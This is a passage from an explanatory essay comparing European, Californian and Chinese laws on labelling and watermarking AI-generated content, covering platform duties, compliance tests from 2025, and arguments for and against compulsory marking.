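Services that imitate people's writing, voices or faces, or that produce realistic scenes, must add a label that tells the audience, by sight or sound, that the result is artificial. Text carries the label at its beginning, end or another suitable place, and video shows it on the opening frame. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

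China's hidden labels go into the file's metadata and record that the content is generated, along with the provider that made it and a reference number. The measures encourage providers to add a watermark but don't require one, so the hidden label can be lost as easily as other metadata.

The rules for platforms partly make up for this. A platform that distributes content must check what people upload and choose one of three labels:

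| What the platform finds | Label it must show |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as generated | Generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that the content is generated | Possibly generated |
| Neither, but visible labels or other traces of generation | Suspected to be generated |

The platform also writes its own name and a reference number into the metadata. Users who post generated content must declare it, and the platform must provide a way to do so. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

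The label for suspected content relies on passive detection and so has the same weaknesses. If users post 10 million genuine pictures a day and the platform's detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, the platform would mislabel 10,000 of them daily. A photographer whose picture is mislabeled may have no easy way to prove it is genuine.

A user can ask a provider for output with no visible label. The provider may agree after explaining the user's responsibilities, but must then keep a record for at least six months of who received the content. This comes much closer to misuse control than anything in Article 50, because the provider must keep details of the people who get the least conspicuous fakes, and other Chinese rules require users to register under their real identity. It also means that a satirist or dissident who wants an unlabelled picture has to leave a trail that the authorities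 can follow.

### Whether platforms keep and show marks

Tests in 2025 suggested that voluntary labelling worked badly. In October, the Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social platforms and reported the results in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real*. The file carried Content Credentials when it left Sora. Only YouTube told viewers it was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

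In *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering* (2025), the news site Indicator measured how often platforms label generated content. It published 516 posts with generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which all belong to companies that had promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled about 30% of the posts.

Part of the problem was that many generators did not mark their images adequately. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image-generation systems in *Missing the Mark* and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them. Only 18% had the kind of visible label the AI Act requires for deepfakes. If these findings and the one about platforms held for the same pictures, most fakes would have had no adequate mark to begin with, and platforms would have ignored the marks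 on many of the rest.

These tests all predate August 2026, so they don't measure compliance with the European or Californian rules. The share of generators that mark their output has probably risen since, because the large providers now have a legal reason to do it. Platforms' display of those marks is less likely to have improved in Europe, where Article 50 still leaves it voluntary.

### The three laws compared

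| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and professional users | Large providers, then platforms, download sites and device makers | Providers, platforms and users who post |
| Generated text | Covered, from 200 tokens under the code | Not covered | Covered |
| What platforms must do | Nothing under Article 50 | Show and keep standard provenance data from 2027 | Look for metadata and other traces, then label |
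| What authorities can check | Whether marks and detectors work as well as is feasible | Whether the detector and disclosures exist and contain the required details | Whether files and posts carry the right labels |
| What an offender can still do | Post a private deepfake without a label, or use an open-weight model | Generate text, or share a screenshot without metadata | Strip the metadata, make no declaration and hope the platform suspects nothing |

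China's law covers the most steps between the generator and the audience, and it is the only one of the three that gives ordinary people a general duty to declare the fakes they post. California's platform rule may do more for viewers than the EU's marking rule, because people will see the information without having to look for a detector. The EU places the broadest duty on technology, since it requires marks to be effective, but regulators will find effectiveness much harder to check than a missing label.

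An offender can get around all three laws by running an open-weight model abroad that doesn't mark its output. In China, the offender still has to get the output past a platform that checks for traces of generation. In Europe and California, no provider or platform has to treat unmarked content as suspicious.

### The case for making marks compulsory

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argues that Europeans have a right to know whether AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read. "Transparency is how we protect trust", she adds in a press release reproduced in *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). On this view, marking is worthwhile even if it catches no offenders, because it informs people about ordinary content.

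Competition is another good argument for requiring marks by law. If only one provider marks its text, it may lose customers to those that don't, as OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users suggested. Each company then has a reason to wait for the others, even if all of them would accept a common rule. A law removes most of that reason. OpenAI released a text watermark only once the law required one, which supports this argument.

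A common rule also makes a detector's negative results more informative. The journalist thought a picture was equally likely to be real or generated. When half of all generated pictures carried a mark, a negative result left a 34% chance that the picture was generated. If nine in ten carried one, the chance would be 11%.

### The main objections

Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *AI Watermarking Won't Curb Disinformation* (2024) that people who want to deceive can remove a mark or use a tool that never adds one, so a requirement mostly affects people who had no intention of deceiving anyone. The evidence on paraphrasing, fine-tuning and open-weight models supports him about determined offenders. It is less relevant to careless ones, such as the maker of the McConnell fake, who used a tool that marks its output.

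Labels may also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed news headlines to about 5,300 people, some of whom saw warnings on some of the false ones. Those people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate than did people who saw no warnings. The experiment tested fact-checkers' warnings, not AI labels, so the effect of marking laws could be larger or smaller. But the mechanism carries over easily. The more often viewers see labels on generated pictures, the more readily they will take a picture without one as real, and the most damaging fakes are the least likely to be labelled.

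Even groups that favour provenance data worry about privacy. WITNESS objected that the second draft of the code acknowledged privacy risks for watermarks and logs but not for signed metadata, the most widely applicable method. It considered existing data protection law insufficient because people disagree about what counts as personal data in such a record. A timestamp and the name of the software could help to identify someone who documents police violence and uses an AI tool to blur faces. Under the final code, signatories are to leave privacy-sensitive details out of the richer, optional metadata. This partly addresses the objection, but much will depend on what companies consider sensitive.

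In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday accept the aim of marking but argue that providers have little incentive to deploy marks that are robust and open to audit, and that a legal duty without standards and independent checks will produce symbolic compliance. The European code is open to this criticism because signatories choose their own tests and outside experts are optional. Regulators can ask for the documents and for access to the detector, but they have no agreed benchmark to compare the results with. Until they have one, a provider whose text mark disappears after light paraphrasing can plausibly claim to have met the same legal standard as one whose image mark survives almost everything.
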